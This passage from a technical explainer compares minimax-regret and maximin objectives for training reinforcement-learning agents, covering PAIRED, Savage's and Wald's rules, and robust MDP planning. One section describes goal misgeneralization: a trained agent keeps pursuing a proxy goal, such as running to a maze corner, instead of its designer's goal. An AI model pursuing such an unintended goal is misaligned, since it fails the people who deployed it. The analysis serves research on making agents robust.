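with one sum over policies and one over levels. This is linear in the agent's probabilities when the adversary's are fixed, and linear in the adversary's when the agent's are fixed, which is what the standard minimax theorem requires. The same proof works for the game over returns. In the example with the two junctions, the regret 1 − p² is not linear in p, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

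Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open how far the result extends beyond finite sets of levels. Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024) prove a version for continuous states and actions in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*. It requires regret to be bounded and the set of levels to be compact, which for a physical quantity such as friction roughly means a range that includes both end points. Each policy's regret must also vary continuously with the level, so that a small change to the level never makes regret jump. This can fail in practice, since a robot that heads for a gap in a wall may succeed when the gap is just wide enough and fail completely when it is a millimetre narrower. The theorem shows that the two players' guarantees are equal, but it does not establish that an exact MMER policy exists. The agent may only be able to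 get as close to M as it likes without reaching it.

Averaging the parameters of two neural networks generally doesn't give a coin toss between their policies, so there may be a gap between minimax and maximin regret over the policies that one network can represent, even if the network has a memory. A designer could avoid this by keeping several trained networks and drawing one at random at the start of each episode.

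Near-equilibria can exist even when exact equilibria don't, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the bound is tighter in that case. The policy in an (ε,δ)-equilibrium is within ε + δ − Δ of M. Suppose that, at the two junctions, the mouse tosses a coin each time and the adversary plays each level half the time. The mouse could lower its regret from 0.75 to 0.5 by always turning left, so ε = 0.25. The adversary has nothing to gain by changing its strategy, so δ = 0. Subtracting the gap, Δ = 0.25, leaves zero, so the mouse's policy is an exact MMER policy. In general, however, the designer can't easily find out how large the gap is.

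### PAIRED and its second agent

So far the adversary has known what the comparator earns on every level. In PAIRED, a second learning agent takes the comparator's place, which makes the game one of three players. Dennis and colleagues call the agent that the designer wants to train the protagonist, and the second agent the antagonist. If π is the protagonist's policy and α the antagonist's, the score on a level θ is

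V(α;θ) − V(π;θ)

The adversary and the antagonist both try to raise this score, and the protagonist tries to lower it. The protagonist and antagonist cannot affect each other's returns, so each does best by maximising its own return on the levels it meets. Dennis and colleagues tried rewarding these two agents either with the score or with their own returns. Training on returns led the agents to solve longer mazes, perhaps because the other agent's varying performance made the score a noisy signal. For the experiments on new mazes, however, they selected settings that trained the agents on the score.

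The theorem guarantees that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if two conditions hold. First, the three players must be in a Nash equilibrium. Second, the antagonist and the adversary must jointly be playing a best response to the protagonist, meaning that they couldn't raise the score even by changing the antagonist's policy and the level at the same time.

Under the joint condition, the antagonist and adversary do best when the adversary chooses the level on which the protagonist has the most regret and the antagonist follows an optimal policy there. The score is then the protagonist's largest true regret. Because the two act as a single adversary in equilibrium with the protagonist, the proof for two players applies. Dennis and colleagues invoke the minimax theorem here, but they don't need it because they have already assumed an equilibrium.

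Without the joint condition, the conclusion can be badly wrong. Suppose that both agents always stay on the riverbank and the adversary always chooses level B, where the bridge is down. Both agents earn 0.1 and the score is 0. Neither agent can do better, because 0.1 is the highest return available on B. The adversary can't do better alone either, because on A both agents would earn 0.2 and the score would still be 0. This is a Nash equilibrium of the three-player game, yet the protagonist's true regret on A is 0.8. The score would reveal this regret only if the adversary switched to A and the antagonist started crossing, and neither change raises the score on its own. The same could happen in a maze, where the adversary has no incentive to build a type of level that neither agent has learned to solve.

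Dennis and colleagues prove the weaker result that, in any Nash equilibrium of the three players, the protagonist's return is at least as high as the antagonist's on every level. The protagonist could always copy the antagonist, so the score can't be above zero on the level the adversary chooses. Since that level has the highest score, the score can't be above zero on any level. The strength of this result depends on the antagonist. When both agents stay on the riverbank, the protagonist matches an antagonist that is no better than itself. If the antagonist were optimal on every level, the protagonist would have to be too. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the coordination would be unnecessary with a capable antagonist.

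That reasoning works when one policy can be optimal on every level. At the hidden bridge no such policy exists, and even the joint condition is hard to meet. If the antagonist doesn't know which level the adversary has drawn, the protagonist can copy its policy and hold the average score to zero. But the joint condition requires the score to equal the protagonist's largest true regret, which is at least 4/45. The theorem's conditions can therefore hold here only if the antagonist's policy changes with the level, crossing when the adversary plays A and staying when it plays B.

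Treating the antagonist and adversary as one player allows for this, but the maze experiments don't, because the antagonist there is a single network with the same restricted view as the protagonist, and it doesn't see the fresh random input that the adversary receives for each level. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove a related result about a comparator that knows the level distribution but not the level. If two levels have no optimal policy in common, the game against this comparator has a minimax gap, meaning that an agent that moves second can match the comparator exactly, but one that moves first can't avoid some regret. PAIRED's theorem is therefore most reassuring for problems in which a single policy is optimal on every level.

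Dennis and colleagues also tested what happens when the antagonist and adversary can't coordinate. In one variant, a population of agents attempted each level, and the score was the best agent's return minus the population's average. In the other, whichever of two agents was doing better at the time served as the antagonist. Both variants produced simpler mazes than the original PAIRED, and their agents did worse on unfamiliar mazes, although they still solved some difficult test mazes that agents trained on random levels or against a return-minimising adversary could not. The results fit the theory, but the variants also changed how the score was calculated, so the loss of coordination may not be the only cause. The tests used five random seeds and one kind of maze, and Dennis and colleagues call for checks in other domains.

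## The case for minimising the largest regret

If walls seal off the cheese in even one maze, every policy's lowest return is 0, so the maximin objective gives a mouse that solves every other maze the same score as one that never moves. The sealed maze adds no regret, because no policy can do better there, so the largest regret depends only on mazes where the mouse's choices make a difference. Supporters of the regret objective argue that an agent should be judged only against what it could have achieved, so that unsolvable levels don't determine how it behaves elsewhere.

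### Savage's argument

The statistician Leonard Savage made this case in 1951, in a review of Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions*. According to Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* (2011), Savage accused Wald of confusing negative income with loss. Negative income is what a decision maker earns with the sign reversed, while loss is the shortfall from the most they could have earned in the same state of the world. The two are equal only if the best possible income is zero in every state. Minimising the largest negative income gives the maximin rule, which Savage called "ultrapessimistic", while minimising the largest loss gives the minimax regret rule.

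Savage's main complaint was that a maximin decision maker may ignore any amount of evidence. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book whose first edition appeared in 1954, gives an example from Hodges and Lehmann. A person watches n tosses of a coin with an unknown probability of heads, p, and then names a number g between 0 and 1 as a forecast of the next toss. The fine is (1 − g)² if the coin lands heads and g² if it lands tails, so the average fine is

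p(1 − g)² + (1 − p)g² = (g − p)² + p(1 − p)

Even a forecaster who knew p would incur the last term, p(1 − p), which is largest for a fair coin, at 1/4. A forecast of one half has an expected loss of exactly 1/4 whatever p is, and any other forecast has a larger expected loss if the coin is fair. The maximin rule therefore requires a forecast of one half, which is best for the coin that is hardest to predict, even after a thousand heads in a row.

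Regret leaves out the unavoidable term, so only (g − p)² remains. The minimax regret forecast does use the tosses, and its expected regret is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every p. After 100 tosses this is about 0.002, while always forecasting one half has a regret of up to 0.25.

The same thing happens in medicine. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that a maximin planner choosing between treatments ignores the results of a randomised trial, whatever they are. Suppose the standard treatment cures 60% of patients and a new one might cure any proportion. Staying with the standard treatment guarantees 60%. If the new treatment cures only 50%, the trial will still occasionally look good by chance, and any rule that switches after good results will then switch to the worse treatment. The rule's expected cure rate in the worst case is therefore below 60%, so the maximin planner never switches.

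Minimax regret may share this fault. Parmigiani argued in 1992 that it too can lead a decision maker to ignore extensive information, as Sadler (2015) notes in *Minimax and the value of information*. The coin example is therefore clearer evidence against maximin than for minimax regret.

Savage also argued for using regret in group decisions. If the members of a group assign different probabilities to events, each will judge a proposed action by how far it falls short of the one they think best. According to Giocoli, Savage defended the action with the smallest maximum shortfall as a compromise that goes against anyone's opinion as little as possible. Two engineers who disagree about whether the bridge is up could use the rule to choose an action without first settling their disagreement.

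### A guarantee for every level distribution

When the policy observes the level, a low maximum regret guarantees a good average return no matter how often each level occurs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ε-approximate MMER policy π satisfies

V(π;Λ) ≥ [max over π′ of V(π′;Λ)] − ε, for every level distribution Λ

When the policy observes the level, the smallest achievable maximum regret, M, is 0. An ε-approximate minimax expected regret (MMER) policy then has an average regret of at most ε under any distribution of levels. This average regret equals the gap between the policy's average return and the best achievable average return, so that gap is also at most ε.

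Suppose an agent on the riverbank can see the bridge but makes some mistakes. It crosses 95% of the time when the bridge is up and stays 60% of the time when it is down. Its regret is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 on level A and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 on level B. Its average return is therefore 0.04 below the best possible, however often the bridge is up.

Conversely, if a policy comes within ε of the best average return under every distribution, its average regret is at most ε even under the worst one. Since M = 0, the policy is then an ε-approximate MMER policy. A designer who wants this kind of robustness therefore needs an approximate MMER policy, whatever method they use to find it. Statisticians value low maximum regret for a similar reason. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes a treatment rule with low maximum regret as near-optimal in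 every possible state.

The tolerance ε is an absolute amount of return, so the guarantee is weak on levels where the best return is small. With ε = 0.1, an agent could always cross on level B and earn nothing. If γ is 0.99 and the cheese is 300 steps away, finding it yields a return of about 0.05, so a tolerance of 0.05 would allow the mouse to ignore it.

The guarantee covers every distribution over the levels in the set, but doesn't extend to levels outside it. If every maze in the set has one piece of cheese, the theorem doesn't apply to the mouse's behaviour in a maze with two. The guarantee is also weaker when the level is hidden, because the permitted shortfall then grows by an amount that depends on the irreducible regret.

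### Goal misgeneralization

Abdel Sadek et al. use the guarantee to address a failure called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains capable in new situations but acts as if it were pursuing a goal its designer didn't intend. Langosco et al. and Shah et al. both demonstrated this failure in 2022.

Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner of nearly every training maze. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner earns almost as much in training as one that has learned to find the cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the first mouse may still run to the corner and stay there. "Go to the corner" is a proxy goal, a goal that leads to nearly the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels but very different behaviour in some others.

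Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, as in a maze with the cheese in the corner. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has a true-goal return more than C below the maximum. Most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing, because a mouse can take an optimal route to the corner without touching the cheese. Training on non-distinguishing levels does not teach the mouse to stop pursuing the proxy.

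They then consider a training distribution in which a fraction α of levels are C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, and a deployment distribution in which the fraction is β, which is higher. Returns for both goals lie between 0 and 1. If α is at most ε, they prove, some policy has all three of these properties:

- its average return in training is within ε of the best possible
- it is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment
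- its average return for the true goal in deployment is more than βC below the best possible

On each distinguishing level, this policy behaves in a way that is optimal for the proxy but loses more than C for the true goal. On the other levels, it can follow any behaviour that is optimal for the proxy, since that behaviour is also optimal for the true goal. In training, the policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C on a fraction β of the levels.

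Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, C is 0.9, and every deployment level is distinguishing. A policy that ignores the true goal then loses at most 0.01 on average in training but more than 0.9 in deployment. A designer who maximises expected value (MEV) in training and accepts any policy within 0.01 of the best could end up with this policy. It is not a 0.01-approximate MMER policy, because its largest regret is above 0.9. Any 0.01-approximate MMER policy loses at most 0.01 in deployment.

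The MEV theorem shows only that this bad policy is among the acceptable ones, so training might still find a better one. The result also depends on the approximation, because when the policy observes the level, an exact MEV policy is optimal on every level with positive probability in training, including the rare ones.

The comparison also uses the same ε for two very different standards. A policy can fail completely on one level in a hundred and still have an average shortfall of only 0.01, but a maximum regret of 0.01 rules out failure on any level where success is worth more than that. A designer could make the MEV standard stricter. If 1% of training levels were distinguishing, a policy within 0.0001 of the best average return would lose at most 0.01 on average across those levels. But the loss to be detected in training would be a hundred times smaller, and the policy could still lose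 more than 0.01 on average in deployment if the worst of those levels were more common there.

A regret-maximising adversary makes such losses easier to detect. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can move the cheese away from the corner, which raises the average regret in training from at most 0.01 to more than 0.9. The designer doesn't have to know about the corner or guess the proxy goal. But the adversary has to find the rare levels, and in the experiments, current methods sometimes failed to find them.

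The argument also assumes that the reward is correct on rare levels, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge it may be wrong. Suppose a designer wants the mouse to go to the cheese, but rewards it for touching the nearest yellow object. In a few mazes, that object is a lamp. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has regret in those mazes under the faulty reward, so the adversary would use them to train it to go to the lamp. Ordinary training might not have changed the intended behaviour, because the lamp mazes are rare.

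### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Dennis and colleagues give another argument for regret, which applies to tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose every return falls into one of two bands, with every success worth more than any failure. The gap is the difference between the worst success and the best failure. Their theorem has three further conditions:

- the spread of returns among successes is smaller than the gap
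- the spread among failures is also smaller than the gap
- some single policy succeeds on every level where success is possible

The conclusion is that every minimax regret policy also succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Where success is possible, the policy in the third condition has a regret of at most the spread among successes, and where success is impossible, at most the spread among failures. Its largest regret is therefore smaller than the gap. A policy that fails where success is possible has a regret at least as large as the gap, so it can't be a minimax regret policy.

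Without the first condition, a large success on one level can outweigh a small success on another. Suppose a careful policy earns 10 on each of two levels, while a bold one earns 100 on the first and 0, a failure, on the second. The careful policy's largest regret is 90, on the first level, and the bold policy's is 10, on the second. Minimax regret therefore selects the bold policy, even though the careful one succeeds on both levels.

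The second condition matters because some failures are worse than others. A robot that tries to reach its goal might earn 10 on a level with a route, but damage itself and earn −100 on a level without one. If it stays still, it earns 0 on both levels. The largest regret is 100 for trying and only 10 for staying still, so minimax regret selects staying still, and the robot never reaches the goal, even when there is a route.

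The third condition always holds when the policy observes the level. It can fail when the level is hidden. For example, if the cheese is behind one of three closed doors and the agent can open only one, no policy succeeds on every level, so the conclusion can't hold whichever objective is used.

Dennis and colleagues also show that the other two objectives lack this property. In their example for maximin, one policy earns 0 on both levels, and another earns 100 on the first level and −1 on the second. Both 0 and −1 count as failures. Maximin favours the first policy because its lowest return is 0 rather than −1, even though no policy can succeed on the second level. If the agent must choose one of the two, minimax regret favours the second policy, because its largest regret is 1, compared with 100 for the first.

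Their example for MEV has five levels. A safe policy earns 75 on all of them, which counts as a success. There are also five risky policies, each of which fails on a different level, earning 0, and earns 100 on the other four. Under any level distribution, the expected returns of the risky policies average 80, so at least one of them expects 80 or more. MEV therefore never chooses the safe policy. Minimax regret does, because the safe policy's largest regret is 25, while each risky policy's is 100.

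This last result holds only if the agent doesn't randomise. If it picks one of the five risky policies at random for each episode, its average return is 80 on every level. Its expected regret is 20, lower than the safe policy's 25, although it fails in one episode out of five. The theorem doesn't rule this out because random choices among policies can produce average returns between the two bands. A designer who cares about succeeding every time would have to build that into the rewards, for example by penalising failure much more heavily. A large enough penalty would lead MEV to choose the safe policy as well.

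### When averaging is the better choice

Supporters of MEV reply that if the designer knows the deployment distribution, the average return under it is what the agent will earn in the long run, so no policy can do better there than one that maximises it. When the level is hidden, an MMER policy can do much worse. Suppose the bridge is up 1% of the time. Always staying earns 0.101 on average, while the MMER policy, which crosses eight times out of nine, earns about 0.020. It gives up four fifths of the achievable return to guard against a situation the designer knows is rare.

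When the agent can observe the level, one policy can be optimal on every level, so the two objectives need not conflict. Averaging still has an advantage if the network is too small or trained too briefly to do well on all of them. It then makes sense to accept more mistakes on rare levels to make fewer on common ones.

A designer who doesn't know the distribution can use a subjective one. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes this Bayesian approach as perhaps the most widely discussed in decision theory. Savage himself moved towards it. In the first part of his 1954 book, he proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain consistency axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under some subjective probabilities. By 1961, as Giocoli recounts, he was calling the minimax theory of statistics "an acknowledged failure".

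Savage illustrates the problem with another version of the coin example. After 100,000 tosses, the usual estimate of p is the proportion of heads. The minimax regret estimate is slightly closer to one half. If the coin is fair, the usual estimate has an expected squared error 0.64% larger than the minimax one. When p is more than about 0.04 away from one half, the usual estimate is better, and if the coin always lands heads it has no error. Savage calculates that anyone who gives less than an 84% probability to p lying between 0.4 and 0.6 should prefer the usual estimate. The minimax regret estimate takes no account of such opinions, and its error is larger for most values of p in exchange for a tiny improvement near one half.

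He concluded that the rule was at best a rule of thumb, and he said the same in reply to the objection that adding an option can change which of the others the rule selects. But he still saw a use for it when a person's probabilities are too vague to guide a decision. A designer with 3 × 10²⁹ possible mazes may well be in that position.

Partial knowledge can be useful too. Suppose the designer knows only that the bridge is up at most one day in ten. They can treat each probability from 0 to 0.1 as a separate level, where the bridge is up with that probability. Crossing has the higher average return only if the bridge is up more than one day in nine, so staying is optimal on every level and has zero regret.

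## The case for maximising the lowest expected return

A rover has to set its power budget for the day before it knows whether a dust storm is coming. Under a careful policy, it ends the day with 3 hours of battery in a storm and 20 in clear weather. Under a bold policy, it ends with 40 hours in clear weather but runs out in a storm, which scores 0. If these are the only two policies, the careful one has a largest regret of 20 and the bold one a largest regret of 3, so minimax regret selects the bold one. Supporters of the maximin objective think regret is the wrong measure. The bold policy's regret is small because no policy could have saved much power in a storm, but the rover still stops working. They want to guarantee the highest possible minimum return, so they would choose the careful policy, which leaves the rover at least 3 hours of battery in either case.

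A heavier penalty for failure would fix this example, because the bold policy has the larger regret once the score for running out falls below −17. But the designer has to set that score, and it is often hard to estimate how bad failure would be. The maximin rule selects the careful policy for any score below 3, so the designer only needs to know that running out is worse than having three hours left.

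The floor also holds for every level distribution. If the lowest expected return of a policy π over all levels is m, then V(π;Λ) ≥ m for every Λ, because an average can't be lower than its smallest term. This is true even when the level is hidden, whereas the corresponding guarantee for regret weakens. An agent that always stays on the riverbank earns at least 0.1 on average, however often the bridge is up.

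However, the floor applies only to averages within a level. A rover that averages three hours of battery in storms may still run out in some of them. The floor can also be too low to be useful, because a single level where every policy does badly lowers it for all of them.

### Wald's rule and its axioms

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, derived a more general version of Wald's rule from conditions on a person's preferences, without treating nature as an opponent. Applied to policies and levels, their rule ranks each policy by

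J(π) = min over Λ in C of V(π;Λ)

where C is a set of level distributions. The person works out the policy's average return under every distribution in C and counts only the lowest. If C contains every level distribution, this is Wald's rule, and if C contains just one, it is MEV. Most sets lie in between. Suppose a designer thinks the bridge is up on between 20% and 60% of days. Crossing then earns at least 0.2 on average and staying at least 0.12, so this designer's agent crosses, although Wald's rule would make it stay.

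Four of the conditions are standard: the person can compare any two policies, the comparisons are never circular, small changes to a policy don't change its ranking abruptly, and a policy that is at least as good on every level ranks at least as high. Two more conditions make the rule cautious.

The first is uncertainty aversion, which means that if the person is indifferent between two policies, they like a random mixture of the two at least as much as either one. Suppose cheese worth 1 is behind the left door in one level and behind the right door in another, and the mouse may open only one door. If it always opens the same door, it gets 0 in one of the levels, but if it chooses by coin toss, its expected return is 0.5 in both.

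The second condition, certainty-independence, weakens the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Under the full axiom, mixing two policies with the same third policy never changes which of the two is better. Wald's rule violates this in the doors example. It ranks "left" and "right" equally because both have a lowest expected return of 0. An equal mixture with "right" turns "left" into a coin toss, which raises its lowest expected return to 0.5, but leaves "right" unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler require the axiom to hold only when the third policy earns the same on every level, because such a policy can't offset a weakness on a particular level.

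Unless the person is indifferent among all policies, their preferences determine C uniquely. The theorem doesn't specify what C ought to contain, so it supports caution about uncertain probabilities more than it supports Wald's rule. Milnor's axioms do single out Wald's rule, partly by excluding any use of probabilities. For instance, the choice must not change when the levels are renamed or when one is split into two identical copies.

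These axioms don't always single out maximin. Puppe and Schlag (2006) let different states have different sets of possible payoffs, and found that the axioms still lead to maximin if the payoffs achievable in different states overlap. But if the payoffs in some states are always lower than in all the others, the axioms also allow a rule that ignores the bad states. In the bridge example, returns run from 0 to 0.1 on level B and from 0.2 to 1.0 on level A, so someone could accept Milnor's axioms and disregard level B entirely. Puppe and Schlag report a similar result for minimax regret, so this doesn't favour either rule.

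### Planning against the worst case

Wald's objective has a well-developed theory of planning, which began with work on robust Markov decision processes by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui in 2005. In this approach, the designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy whose lowest expected return across the set is highest. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) is a recent introduction.

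The standard methods require the uncertainty set to be rectangular, which means that nature chooses the transition probabilities separately in each state. A choice in one state then doesn't restrict the choices in any other. In a stricter version, called (s,a)-rectangularity, nature also chooses separately for each action. The worst-case value of a state, v(s), then satisfies the robust Bellman equation:

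v(s) = max over π of [ min over P of Σ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a) (r + γv(s′)) ]

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′, and r is the reward for the move. The agent picks its action probabilities for this one state, and nature picks the worst transition probabilities from that state. The values of the next states account for everything that happens later.

Suppose a robot at a junction can reach a goal worth 1 by crossing a ledge, which takes one step, or by following a corridor, which takes three. Each step multiplies the value by 0.9. The robot falls off the ledge with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and a fall earns nothing. The corridor is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the ledge is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in the worst case, so the robot takes the corridor. The planner can then use 0.73 as the value of this junction when it assesses the one before it, and so on back to the start.

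If the robot can revisit states, there is no last junction to start from. The planner can instead begin with any guess at the values and apply the equation repeatedly. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99, about 460 passes reduce it to a hundredth of its original size. Grand-Clément shows that when the rectangular set is also convex and compact, some policy that depends only on the current state does as well as any policy with memory.

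*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Suilen and Pérez, 2026) proves that an algorithm called robust policy iteration finds the maximin policy in polynomial time for (s,a)-rectangular sets described by linear inequalities, if the discount factor is fixed. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If the discount factor can vary with the problem, nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and finding one would answer a long-standing open question about another class of games.

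Rectangularity can also make the modelled worst case worse than anything that could happen. Suppose a robot's route crosses two ledges on opposite sides of a ridge. Wind from either side raises the probability of a fall to 0.3 on one ledge and lowers it to 0.1 on the other, so the robot survives both with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. A rectangular model lets the wind blow against the robot on both ledges, which gives 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A detour with a survival probability of 0.55 would look safer, although it is more dangerous in either wind.

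A rectangular model can also remove the chance to learn. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the agent faces the same choice every second step. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to nothing, and nature decides at the start which is which. An agent with memory can guess once, see the result and choose correctly from then on. With γ = 0.9, it can guarantee an expected return of about 4.29, while an agent without memory can guarantee only 2.37, by tossing a coin each time. If nature may also choose probabilities in between, which makes the set convex, it can make each action succeed half the time. There is then nothing to learn, and no agent can guarantee more than 2.37.

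The uncertainty set for the mazes in earlier sections is not rectangular. A single wall can block moves from up to four neighbouring cells, so nature can't choose what happens in each cell separately. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) proves that only rectangular uncertainty sets work in full generality with dynamic programming, the state-by-state method above.

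Without rectangularity, maximin planning can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm. *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) proves this for a model that couples the uncertainty in different states, even when the possibilities in each state lie on a line between two alternatives. Even finding a given policy's lowest return can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément shows this with an agent that has no choices and earns a reward only in its starting state. In the worst case, the agent is kept away from that state for as long as the constraints linking the states allow. Finding the lowest return requires working out whether some route visits every state exactly once before returning to the start, which is a well-known hard problem.

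### Why regret is harder to compute

Maximin has a practical advantage whether or not rectangularity holds, because it doesn't need the best possible return on each level as a comparator. A shortest-path search quickly finds this return in a small maze, but for a robot with many joints it may be unknown on every level.

Androulakis and Dimitrakakis describe a way to approximate the maximin policy from returns alone. The procedure assigns a weight to each policy in a finite list. In each round, it finds the level distribution on which the weighted mixture has the lowest average return, then increases each policy's weight according to that policy's return on that distribution. If returns lie between −1 and 1, the lowest expected return of the average mixture approaches the highest achievable value. With 100 policies and 10,000 rounds, it is within about 0.043 of that value, provided that the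 returns are exact. A designer could use the same procedure for regret, but would first have to find the best return on every level. Maximin does not need those best returns, but this does not by itself make it easy, since Androulakis and Dimitrakakis see no useful version of the procedure for large problems.

Under rectangular uncertainty, the gap in computational difficulty between the two objectives is wider. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that minimising the largest regret is NP-hard even when the uncertainty is (s,a)-rectangular. Checking whether a given policy's regret is below a given limit is also hard, while calculating its lowest return takes polynomial time.

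The difficulty comes from the comparator, which may pass through the same uncertain places as the agent. To lower the agent's return, nature should make every ledge as dangerous as possible. To raise the agent's regret, nature has to lower the agent's return by more than it lowers the comparator's, so the worst setting for one ledge can depend on the settings of all the others. Engelen and colleagues use this dependence to encode a logic puzzle. Nature assigns "true" or "false" to each appearance of a variable in a formula. One policy gains if the assignments satisfy the formula, and the other loses more when more variables have the same value everywhere they appear. The difference between their returns reaches its maximum of 2 only if some consistent assignment satisfies the formula, and deciding whether one exists is a standard hard problem.

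In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Ghavamzadeh, Petrik and Chow (2016) found a similar result for regret measured against a fixed baseline policy. Minimising this regret is NP-hard in general, but takes polynomial time if the designer knows exactly how the environment behaves under the baseline, because then only the agent's return is uncertain.

In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) seem to contradict these results. They claim that dynamic programming minimises the largest regret exactly when the uncertainties are independent (their term for (s,a)-rectangularity). Their method lets the adversary choose the parameters after seeing each action, and they argue that this gives the adversary no extra power.

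The argument works for return but fails for regret, as a small example shows. A driver can take a toll road that costs 1, or a back road that costs 0 when dry and 2 when muddy. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of 0.5 whether the back road is dry or muddy. But an adversary that sees the choice first can make the back road dry whenever the driver pays the toll, and muddy whenever the driver avoids it. Every policy then appears to have a regret of 1, so the method can't identify the coin toss as the best. The condition of a road not taken doesn't affect the driver's return, but it does affect regret, because the comparator might have taken that road. Over several steps, the same road can count as dry in the calculation for one decision and muddy in the calculation for the next. Rigter and colleagues' method can still be a useful approximation, and in their experiments it did considerably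 better than earlier methods.

Minimising maximum regret can be hard even over a finite list of levels. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies that depend only on the current state. NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, though, and the paper's search algorithm often found a policy and proved it optimal on the benchmarks tested.

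Maximin therefore has a clear computational advantage when the uncertainty is rectangular and the problem is small enough to write down. Neither condition holds for a neural network trained on billions of mazes. In that setting, maximin's main advantage is that a return-minimising adversary can learn from the agent's rewards alone.

### An unused option can change the regret choice

The best-known objection to minimax regret, which Herman Chernoff raised in 1954, is that adding an option can change the agent's choice even if the agent never uses that option. Chernoff's work on axioms for decision rules had already circulated. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) notes that the economist Leonid Hurwicz took the axioms for his own rule from one of Chernoff's discussion papers.

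Suppose the agent at the hidden bridge gets a third action, digging a tunnel. Digging earns 0.9 when the bridge is down. When the bridge is up, digging makes it collapse onto the agent, and the return is −10.

| | Return on A | Return on B | Regret on A | Regret on B | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stay | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dig | −10 | 0.9 | 11 | 0 | 11 |

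When digging is not an option, the MMER policy crosses with probability 8/9. Adding the option to dig raises the best possible return on B from 0.1 to 0.9, so the regret on B rises by 0.8 for both crossing and staying. The policy that crosses with probability 8/9 now has a largest regret of about 0.89, compared with 0.8 for always staying.

No mixture of the three actions does better. Suppose the adversary plays A with probability 0.1. The average regrets are then:

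- cross: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81
- stay: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.8
- dig: 0.1 × 11 = 1.1

Staying is the agent's only best response. The adversary can't gain by changing its distribution, because staying has the same regret on both levels. The two strategies are therefore in equilibrium, and always staying is an MMER policy. It is the only one, because every other policy has an average regret above 0.8 against this adversary. Adding the option to dig has changed the MMER policy from nearly always crossing to always staying, even though the new policy never digs.

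This can't happen under the maximin return objective. If a maximin policy for the larger set of options never uses the new option, that policy was already available before, with the same lowest return. All the old policies are still available, so none of them can have a higher lowest return, and the policy was already maximin. The maximin choice at the bridge does change when digging becomes possible, but only because the agent sometimes digs. It always stays when it can't dig, which guarantees 0.1. Once it can, it digs with probability 1/110 and otherwise stays, which raises the guarantee to about 0.107.

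Wald's and Savage's rules each violate an axiom of Milnor's that the other satisfies. Wald's rule satisfies the axiom that adding an option must not change the ranking of the others. Savage's rule satisfies only a weaker version, which applies when the new option doesn't beat the best existing return on any level. However, Wald's rule violates the axiom that adding the same amount to every option's return on one level must not change the ranking, which Savage's rule satisfies.

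Suppose, for example, that the agent can't dig, and someone pays it an extra 0.5 whenever the bridge is down, whatever it does. The regrets stay the same, so the MMER policy does too, but the maximin policy changes from always staying to crossing with probability 4/9. In 2011, Jörg Stoye compared the rules in a common axiomatic framework and traced the choice between them to the independence axiom, which minimax regret satisfies and maximin violates. A designer who rejects minimax regret because it depends on unused options should consider whether they can accept maximin's dependence on payments that the agent can't affect.

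Supporters of minimax regret also reply that the task usually fixes the set of actions. A robot's motors, for example, don't change between training and deployment. This answers the worry that someone could manipulate the agent by offering it options it won't take, but the designer still has to decide which actions to include in the model. If the robot has a shovel, counting digging as an action can change what the robot does even if it never digs.

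Another reply is that a new option gives information about what was achievable. Once digging is possible, an agent that earns 0.1 on level B is missing much more than before, so level B should count for more. This is convincing when the agent observes the level, since it can then cross on A and dig on B. But in that case the objection doesn't arise. The MMER policy is optimal on every level, so if it never uses the new option, that option hasn't raised the best return on any level, and the regrets are unchanged.

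When the level is hidden, the reply is much weaker. Only an agent that knew the bridge was down could achieve the 0.9, and this agent can't find out. The returns from crossing and from staying are the same as before. If the presence of digging equipment made it more likely that the bridge was down, that would be a good reason to change the policy, but neither objective takes account of how likely each level is.

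## When the two objectives choose different policies

At the hidden bridge, the minimax expected regret (MMER) policy crosses eight times out of nine, while the maximin policy always stays. Both objectives use the same table of returns, but MMER also compares each return with the best return on that level, which is 1.0 when the bridge is up and 0.1 when it is down. The two objectives can disagree only when the best return differs between levels.

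### Levels with equal best returns

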